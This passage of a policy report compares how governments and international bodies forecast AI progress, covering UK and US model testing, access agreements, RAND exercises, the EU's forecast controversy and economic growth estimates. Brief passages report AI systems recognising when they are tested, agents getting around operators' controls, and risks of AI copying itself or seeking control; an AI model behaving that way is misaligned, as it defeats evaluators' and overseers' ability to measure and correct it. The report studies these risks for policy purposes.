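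Many analysts conclude that China's AI strategy relies on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that great powers gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first, though he also thinks China has been weak at diffusion. American export controls make this strategy more attractive, because a country short of advanced chips would struggle to compete over the largest training runs. GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario describes how the strategy could succeed. In it, progress slows and companies compete on price and industrial build-out, which suits China's energy supply and manufacturing.

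Others think China is also pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month and backs an institute named after it. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have spoken openly about AGI. However, the Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which would include ordinary chatbots. The Politburo met five months after the launch of ChatGPT, so it may have meant something much less ambitious than an AI that can do most human work.

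The diffusion reading fits the national targets better, but those targets are weak evidence about what China's leaders believe. They are instructions to provincial officials, and a government that wanted AGI would have no reason to assign part of its development to a provincial health bureau. The two aims also require many of the same chips, power stations and engineers. Concentrating China's scarce advanced chips in one or two laboratories would be stronger evidence for the AGI reading, while spreading them across hundreds of firms would support the diffusion reading.

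Chinese officials take the dangers of very capable AI seriously. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It lists the risk that future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The first version described a similar risk a year earlier, and the new one makes preventing loss of control a governing principle. The framework is not binding and gives no date or probability for such AI. But its drafters evidently think such systems are possible, which suggests that Beijing does not see AI purely as an industrial tool.

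### The international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has unusually broad official backing. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mandated the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), so the governments that commissioned the report do not necessarily endorse its findings.

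The experts reviewed evidence published before December 2025. They consider everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030, and find little agreement on which outcome is most likely. If the trends they examined continue, by 2030 AI will complete well-specified software tasks that take a person several days, with an 80% success rate. They think chips and energy can probably support the current growth in training compute until then. Investment may be the tighter limit, because the next generation of training runs could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each.

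Their summary says that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, the smaller figure corresponds to three years ($5^3 = 125$) and the larger to five ($5^5 = 3{,}125$).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperforms people at month-long research projects. Such progress would be a threefold speed-up, well above METR's later central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic.

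The Safety Report uses four scenarios from the OECD to describe what AI could look like in 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, using a literature review, interviews with nine technical experts, foresight exercises and trend extrapolation. The working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

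If progress stalls, AI in 2030 would be able to do tasks that take people hours, but would still make frequent errors and need a lot of help. If progress slows, it would be a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, it would be able to do many professional tasks that take people a month. If progress accelerates, it would match or surpass people at cognitive work in general.

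Hobbs and colleagues score the AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 out of 5 means roughly human level. In the accelerating scenario, AI scores 4 on the two physical abilities and 5 on the rest. They describe AGI as a variant that scores 5 on all nine, and superintelligence as one that exceeds 5 on the cognitive abilities. An AI that could do any desk job but not physical work such as plumbing would therefore fall short of their definition of AGI. GO-Science's definition would apply years earlier, to an AI that could do most desk jobs.

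The extrapolations use METR's time horizons and similar data, starting from the seven-month doubling time for software. In the accelerating scenario each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. If this means that it takes 90% as long, the first $n$ doublings take

$$7\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1}) = 70\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months.}$$

Task length then doubles about 18 times in five years, compared with between 8 and 9 times at a steady pace. The doubling times add up to no more than 70 months, so the formula gives tasks of infinite length after less than six years. It is a reasonable rough description of acceleration for a few years but can't describe what happens after that, and Hobbs and colleagues report the results only as "more than one month".

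Their steady scenario already looks slow. In it, AI can complete 24-day software tasks half the time by mid-2030. If a day means eight working hours, those tasks take 192 hours, which is four doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach that level in mid-2028. If a day means 24 hours, it would take until about May 2029.

The lowest scenarios in both assessments are also out of date, because they describe a plateau at roughly the level of 2025. Progress could still plateau, but if it stopped completely now, AI would probably end up closer to the "slows" scenario than the "stalls" one. AI has improved especially fast at mathematics. Experts cited in the Safety Report gave even odds that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's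 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!".

The four scenarios also suggest a wider spread of expert opinion than the interviews do. When Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, though all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. A finance ministry that wants a central case could reasonably use the middle two scenarios, but a defence ministry would probably care more about the fastest.

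These assessments overlap in their sources and contributors, so their agreement on the same range is not independent confirmation. The Safety Report takes its scenarios from the OECD, and Bengio, who chairs the report, was one of the OECD's nine experts. Another of the nine came from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to write GO-Science's scenarios. That GO-Science's scenarios exclude a plateau is therefore more informative than the three assessments' agreement elsewhere.

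They differ more on loss of control. GO-Science makes it central to its Take-Off scenario. The Safety Report judges that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. The OECD paper is mainly about what AI will be able to do, so governments have to work out the dangers of each scenario for themselves.

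| Body | Dates | Size of the expected effect | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Scenarios for 2030; AGI could come before or well after that | From minimal extra growth to growth like the post-war boom, with mass unemployment in the fastest scenario | Job losses, dependence on the US and, in Take-Off, loss of control |
| European Union | Targets for 2030; no date for AGI in its strategies | A leap towards AGI from the next models, but no estimate of the effect on society | Competitiveness and dependence on foreign technology |
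| China | Adoption targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035; no date for AGI | An "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035 | Industrial strength, with loss of control as a longer-term risk |
| International AI Safety Report | A range for 2030, with a few probabilities from forecasters | From a plateau to AI that surpasses people at cognitive work | Acting too early on weak evidence or too late to prevent harm |
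| OECD working paper | Four scenarios for 2030, without probabilities | From roughly the AI of 2025 to superintelligence | Governments that prepare for only one rate of progress |

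## Where do governments get their evidence?

Governments can test models themselves, run exercises, commission reviews from outside experts, or ask the developers. Developers influence more of this evidence than official documents suggest, because they usually decide who may examine an unreleased model and when.

### How Britain and the United States test models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for cyberattacks, much as METR does for software work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes the method. AISI gives models self-contained problems, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's success rate across the tasks, it calculates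 the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

Each model may use only 2.5 million tokens per task. This limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also makes them understate what newer models can do. Without the limit, newer models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed this to 4.7 months, for models released since late 2024. Over a year, the two rates multiply the length of task by

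$$2^{12/8}\approx 2.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{12/4.7}\approx 5.9.$$

A department that had planned for the tasks AI can complete to get nearly three times as long in a year had to plan for almost six times as long three months later. The newer estimate of the doubling time doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's data.

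Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Eight hours is about 4.9 doublings from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, which would have taken 23 months even at the faster rate. Both models arrived within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

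AISI also tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In AISI's later tests, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small and had no active defences, so ministers cannot tell from these results how often such an attack would work on a well-protected company.

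AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction". A minister who wants a date has to assume that the trend will continue. AISI's own record gives good reason to doubt that, since the trend changed twice in about six months.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not fully independent of ministers or developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Its more than 100 technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Without such people, it would probably run worse tests. AISI publishes its methods and their weaknesses, so outsiders can at least judge its reasoning.

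The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement did not include the results.

CAISI's October guidance on safety practice sets out ten voluntary steps for developers whose AI agents get around an operator's controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. (By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The guidance shows that officials take such incidents seriously, but it doesn't measure how capable the agents are. NIST's newest test platform may be more useful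 for measuring capability. It grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, so developers should find it harder to train their models on the answers.

### Who lets governments see the models

Both institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives CAISI very good access, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. The centre is also vulnerable to political pressure from the White House. Its previous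 director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because officials disliked his ties to the company.

AISI claims "priority access to top models", and Microsoft has signed a similar agreement with it, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Access to a model may cover only one version of it. After AISI had reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which also completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. A government that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated Anthropic's model, even without being misled.

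AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If every company stopped cooperating, AISI could still learn roughly what the best closed models had been able to do about half a year before.

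An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives the US government a second way to get access to models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Models that score above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model even to trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, so a developer can refuse.

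In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement because the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, should check the work. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised the programme's framework, but it did not disclose the metrics or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are good reasons to hide the questions in a test of hacking ability, but the reason for withholding the start date is less clear.

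The European Commission, unlike the American and British institutes, can legally require access to a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act gives it this power, and the detailed procedure for using it, which can end in a fine, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Three months earlier, the Commission was still relying on developers to provide access voluntarily. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic had instead briefed officials on the model's cyber abilities and risks.

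The US government can also obstruct European evaluations. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. If such an order came during a European evaluation, the company might have to break the order or pay a European fine.

### RAND's games

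A government cannot learn from tests of current models whether it would cope with much stronger ones, so researchers also run exercises. RAND held 26 "Day After AGI" games between April 2025 and May 2026, in which players faced a crisis and had to work out a response. The games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. Players came from Asia, Europe and the United States, and included people who had served in government, heads of companies and civil-society groups, AI policy researchers and think-tank staff. RAND reports the results in *Infinite Potential*.

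Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They noted that a government that relies on income tax would lose revenue just as demand for public spending surged. They also worried that a few companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly might mean falling behind.

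RAND's games don't help predict whether or when AGI will arrive, because the designers built the disruption into the scenarios. Running the game 26 times gives a better idea of how experienced people would respond, but it doesn't make the disruption more likely. The players' agreement about jobs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since one of the two scenarios was an economic crisis. The games are better evidence of gaps in government. If 26 groups look for a way to pay displaced workers quickly and keep failing to find one, a finance ministry should probably check whether one exists.

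RAND paid for the games from its own funds, which makes them more independent than most of the evidence governments use. Its staff used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes and then reviewed the result. RAND recommends that governments be able to evaluate frontier AI themselves and not rely on what the laboratories report.

### Commissioned reviews

Expert reviews are independent in a different way, because the government that commissions one chooses the question but doesn't decide the findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most prominent example, still had to rely on published evidence, much of which comes from developers. A review of this size also goes out of date quickly. AISI cut its estimate of the cyber doubling time by almost half within three months of the report's cut-off for evidence.

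The European Commission can also use its Scientific Advice Mechanism, through which national academies nominate scientists to advise it. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes a review that Margrethe Vestager requested through the mechanism while she was a Commission vice-president. The scientists recommended a new European institute. Vestager had asked about AI in research and innovation, which did not require them to estimate when AI would match human reasoning. The Commission's president relied on other sources when she later spoke about that timing.

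### Von der Leyen's forecast

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen told the AI summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Three months later, she presented this as the Commission's own expectation. She told the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May that during negotiations over the current budget "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber).

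She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU allocates about 90% of its spending from the start, and she said that officials in 2019 and 2020 could not have known what the money would be needed for. Her argument did not depend on a date for human-level reasoning.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the documents behind the claim. After about three months, the Commission replied that the estimate rested on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Amodei, Altman and Huang lead companies that profit when governments and investors expect AI to improve quickly.

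On 10 November, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, partly reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the three executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". Its account of the Commission's sources omits Bengio, who is harder to dismiss on those grounds. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Kris Shrishak, a signatory who works for the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane. They argue that the problem extends beyond Brussels, citing Germany's digital minister, who said that machines now surpass human intelligence and also endorsed Huang.

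The Commission did not withdraw the statement in its reply, which RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is a sensible account of a planning assumption, but von der Leyen had made a forecast. The word "approach" allows for AI that comes close to human reasoning without reaching it, but people don't usually say "we expect" to introduce one scenario among several.

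The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the Commission's reply to its request came from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that staff have their own AI tool and that a person always oversees its use. The link raises some doubt about whether whoever wrote the sentence relied much on the four names, though it does not prove that officials looked for support only after the speech.

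The scientists were right to object to the sourcing. Their stronger claim, that the forecast was unscientific hype, is less certain. People with a financial interest in a prediction are sometimes correct, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made this one look more plausible. The Commission could have avoided most of the criticism by keeping the phrase "some expect" from Paris and saying who expected it.

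### What governments and developers each know

Governments have some evidence that companies cannot get. Intelligence services can learn about secret projects in rival countries. CAISI can compare unreleased models from five competing developers, which cannot see one another's models. Agencies also know which of the government's own networks and codes are weak, so they can judge how much harm a new ability would do. On 3 December 2026, US officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The NSA is better placed than the companies to know what those discoveries endanger.

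Developers know more than outsiders about what is coming next. They see a model while it is still in training, and they know how much computing power the next one will get and how much of their research AI already does. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's share of the research the most important early sign of a sudden jump in capability. They think only developers can track it well, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also expect developers to hesitate to share the figure, partly for fear of helping competitors or inviting regulation.

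The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. But the published commitments do not include telling the government how fast AI is speeding up research.

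## Why do official economic forecasts differ from developers' forecasts?

Budget offices expect AI to add 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Amodei thinks it could bring sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year. Some of this gap comes from budget offices having to publish a cautious central figure. The rest comes from disagreement about how quickly an economy can absorb AI and whether AI will speed up research of every kind.

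### What official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects American economic growth to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). Its February outlook (CBO (2026)) lists wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth, but the effect is small. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that, over the decade, the CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year for AI to its forecast of growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in businesses outside farming.

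Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes about twice as much. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. The OBR expects productivity to grow 1.1% a year by 2031, so AI would account for nearly a fifth of that growth.

The IMF treats AI mainly as a source of demand for chips and data centres. In October it forecast world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with 2.3% for the United States in both years, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). These forecasts assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) raised the possibility that AI productivity gains would put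 growth on a higher path. By October the IMF said it "remains to be seen" whether AI spending will lead to faster productivity growth, as quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers collected other people's estimates instead of making its own. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) lists studies in which AI raises GDP by a total of about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. It also cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines that can do every human task raise growth to at least 45% a year. The Council then excludes AGI from its analysis.

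The Council argues that AI investment has already made the lowest estimates look wrong, because it raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because the low estimates are about productivity, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody becomes more productive by using it. The size of the investment effect is also uncertain. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) puts the contribution of AI spending at 0.4 percentage points for 2025 as a whole.

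The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, which is faster than the CBO expects, according to the think tank AEI. Early in 2026, administration officials predicted 3 to 4% growth for that year, the reporters Lawder and Cowan noted. White House forecasts normally assume that the president's policies will take effect and work, while the CBO assumes that current law will continue, so only part of the difference between their forecasts can be due to AI.

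| Forecaster | Figure | Period | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | AI adds 0.1 points a year to business TFP growth | 2026 to 2036 | Central forecast |
| OBR | AI adds 0.2 points a year to productivity growth | By the medium term | Central forecast |
| IMF | World growth of 3.4% from all causes | 2027 | Central forecast |
| Council of Economic Advisers | AI raises GDP by 1 to 45% in total, leaving out AGI | Mostly ten years | Collection of estimates |
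| Trump administration | US growth of 3.0% a year from all causes | Multi-year | Official expectation |
| Amodei | Growth of 10 to 20% a year | No date | Possibility |
| Nadella | World growth of 10% a year | No date | Proposed test for AGI |

Altman predicts that AI will "dwarf" the steam engine, and Hassabis predicts "ten times the Industrial Revolution." Neither prediction can be converted into a growth rate, but both clearly imply far more than 0.2 percentage points a year.

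### Tasks multiplied by savings

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx 4.6\% \times 14.4\% \approx 0.66\%$$

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by assuming that AI could help with about 20% of work and that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of that. Experiments with early chatbots suggested labour savings of about 27%, which he scaled down to 14.4% because labour is only a little over half of costs. Together, these figures imply that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His estimate for GDP, which the Council gives as 0.9 to 1.6%, is higher because firms invest more when productivity rises.

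These inputs are now out of date. The chatbots in the experiments could not do the hours-long software tasks that models can do in 2026, so both the share of tasks and the saving should probably be higher. The CBO's estimate has nonetheless stayed close to Acemoglu's. Its 0.1 points apply to non-farm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of American output, so the equivalent for the whole economy is roughly 0.075 points. The OBR's figure is about three times Acemoglu's.

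Other estimates have not risen steadily either. The Council's list includes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, made a year before Acemoglu's paper, that AI would raise world GDP by 7%, and a September 2025 forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that it would raise American GDP by only 1.5%. This suggests that economists disagree more about which tasks to count and how much firms will save than about how good the latest models are.

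Suppose instead that AI affects 40% of tasks and halves their cost:

$$40\% \times 50\% = 20\%$$

This is 30 times Acemoglu's result, and more than the 14% that one study in the Council's paper attributes to the whole information technology revolution. But spread over ten years, it adds only about 1.8 points to annual growth, which would raise the CBO's forecast for American growth to about 3.6%. Extra investment would raise growth slightly more. In one scenario by Dynan and colleagues, the direct productivity gain is worth nearly 4% of GDP after a decade, and investment and other adjustments raise this to 5%. A proportional increase here would bring growth to slightly over 4% a year, still less than half of Amodei's lower figure.

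The formula is an approximation for small changes. If producers save 20% of their costs, the same resources can produce 25% more, since $1/0.8 = 1.25$. A larger problem is that it measures only a one-off gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. Once firms have made the savings, growth returns to its old rate. The formula leaves out any effect of AI on how quickly people discover new products and methods.

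Developers' forecasts depend on that effect. The CBO expects business TFP to grow 1.1% a year on average over the next three decades. If AI doubled the pace of discovery in every field, and firms adopted the discoveries as quickly as they do now, TFP would grow about 2.2% a year. Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up across the whole economy would give

$$10 \times 1.1\% = 11\% \text{ a year,}$$

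which is close to the bottom of his range. So his growth forecast roughly amounts to applying the biology forecast to everything, and it also needs firms to put new discoveries to use ten times as fast. METR found something like a doubling of pace, for one company's work on AI models. That is a long way from a tenfold increase in farming, construction and medicine, though the feedback between better models and faster research might narrow the difference.

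### Definitions and slow adoption

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different technologies. The Council considers only "narrow" AI, which can do some human tasks but not all, while Amodei describes AI that could do anything a remote worker could. Someone could therefore accept all the Council's estimates and still agree with Amodei about the effects of powerful AI. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the CBO's 1.8% is a forecast of total growth, with no exception for a decade in which powerful AI arrives.

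Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. Once a better model exists, someone has to build a reliable product with it, workers have to learn when to trust the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people also need evidence of safety, which takes time to gather. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same obstacles will slow AI's own progress, because AI can learn some skills only from real-world experience that is expensive or dangerous to collect.

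The AI Futures Project replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that people were already adopting AI much faster than this history would suggest. Its members also expect the most important early use to be inside AI companies, which do not have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. They seem to be right about the speed of adoption, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. But METR estimates that even there the speed-up is only about twofold.

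In a later joint essay, members of both camps said they expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Their main remaining disagreement is about whether companies will do so. An economist who cites slow diffusion as a reason to ignore AGI is therefore assuming that they won't, which is the main point in dispute.

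Recent British data gives some support to both sides. The OBR reports that 30% of businesses used at least one kind of AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. If the share kept rising by 7.5 points a year, it would reach 75% in late 2032. That would be fast compared with electrification, but a firm that uses one tool for one job counts as a user.

The OBR has also looked for AI's effect on output per worker. It would expect productivity to accelerate first in the industries that produce AI and then in those that adopt it.

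| Sector | Early 2016 to late 2019 | Early 2022 to late 2024 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and communications | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Law, science and other professional services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |
| Education | 1.8% | −0.8% | −1.7% |

The figures are average annual growth in output per worker. It is too early to conclude from them whether AI has raised British productivity. The top two rows could reflect an early effect of AI, but hotels and restaurants accelerated by almost as much as professional firms, and chatbots are very unlikely to be the reason. Productivity in finance, where language models can help with much of the work, is growing more slowly than before the pandemic. Data over such short periods is also volatile.

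Slow adoption is a good explanation for low forecasts over the next two or three years. It is less convincing for the CBO's forecast towards 2036, because firms would have time by then to reorganise a lot of work, especially if AI helps them.

### Bottlenecks

Even complete adoption might produce less growth than developers expect, because the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest. Suppose AI does 40% of the economy's tasks for nothing and the workers who used to do them move to the other 60%. If people still need the tasks in the same proportions, output rises to

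$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.67$$

times its old level. Over ten years, this adds about 5.2 points to annual growth, for a total of about 7%. To keep growth at 10% for the whole decade, AI would have to do a little over half of all tasks at no cost by the end of it. Desk work alone might not be enough, since many tasks involve building, cleaning, cooking or caring for people.

The assumption of fixed proportions overstates the limit, because people buy more of what becomes cheap and firms redesign products to need less of what remains expensive. But people want only so much tax advice, and a household that pays almost nothing for it will spend the savings on housing or childcare, where AI may have done little to raise productivity. The economy's growth then depends more and more on the sectors where productivity grows most slowly.

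Bottlenecks are the strongest reason to doubt growth of 10 to 20% in the first few years after AGI. They are less convincing as a permanent limit, because AI that speeds up research might also help engineers build the robots that physical work requires.

 

### What budget offices have to publish

A budget office's forecast describes a central outcome and is not meant to cover every future that its economists take seriously. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. The OBR needs a single central path because it has to judge whether the British government will meet its fiscal targets.

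A central forecast can hide a large chance of something extraordinary. Suppose an economist sees a 20% chance that AI brings growth of 10% a year and an 80% chance that growth stays at 1.8%. The median forecast is 1.8%, exactly as if the economist had never heard of AGI, while the average is

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 1.8\% \approx 3.4\%.$$

The CBO's 1.8% forecast therefore suggests only that its staff consider Amodei's scenario less likely than not before 2036, not that they think he is wrong.

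The alternative scenarios are also mild, which the duty to publish a central forecast doesn't explain. The OBR has tested productivity growth 0.5 percentage points above or below its forecast, which would lower annual borrowing by about £50 billion or raise it by £40 billion. It bases the probability ranges around its GDP forecast on its own past errors, so they don't reflect the effects that a machine able to do most office work could have.

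Dynan and colleagues, who include a former CBO director, consider somewhat larger effects, but they don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI adds 1 point a year to TFP growth and reduces the number of workers by 6%. In the mildest, an extra 0.5 points of growth a year makes the economy 16% larger after three decades than it would otherwise be. Growth of 10% a year would make it about 17 times its present size over the same period.

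The CBO has a practical reason to be cautious. If it counted on an AI boom that never came, Congress might already have borrowed against it. The extra 0.5 points are projected to leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after 30 years, but Dynan and colleagues warn that much of this reduction might not happen, because Congress would probably spend more as the country got richer.

Developers' inside information could also explain some of the gap. If it were the main cause, official forecasts should rise as the information becomes public. The CBO has had little chance to respond, since it finalised its economic forecast in December 2025. But the OBR left its medium-term TFP forecast unchanged between March and October 2026, even though Anthropic published detailed evidence of faster AI research in June. The OBR closed its main forecast before METR's review of Anthropic, so its next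 one will be a better test. For now, the OBR seems to be waiting for AI to have a visible effect on output, and private benchmark scores would not change that.

### Independent forecasts

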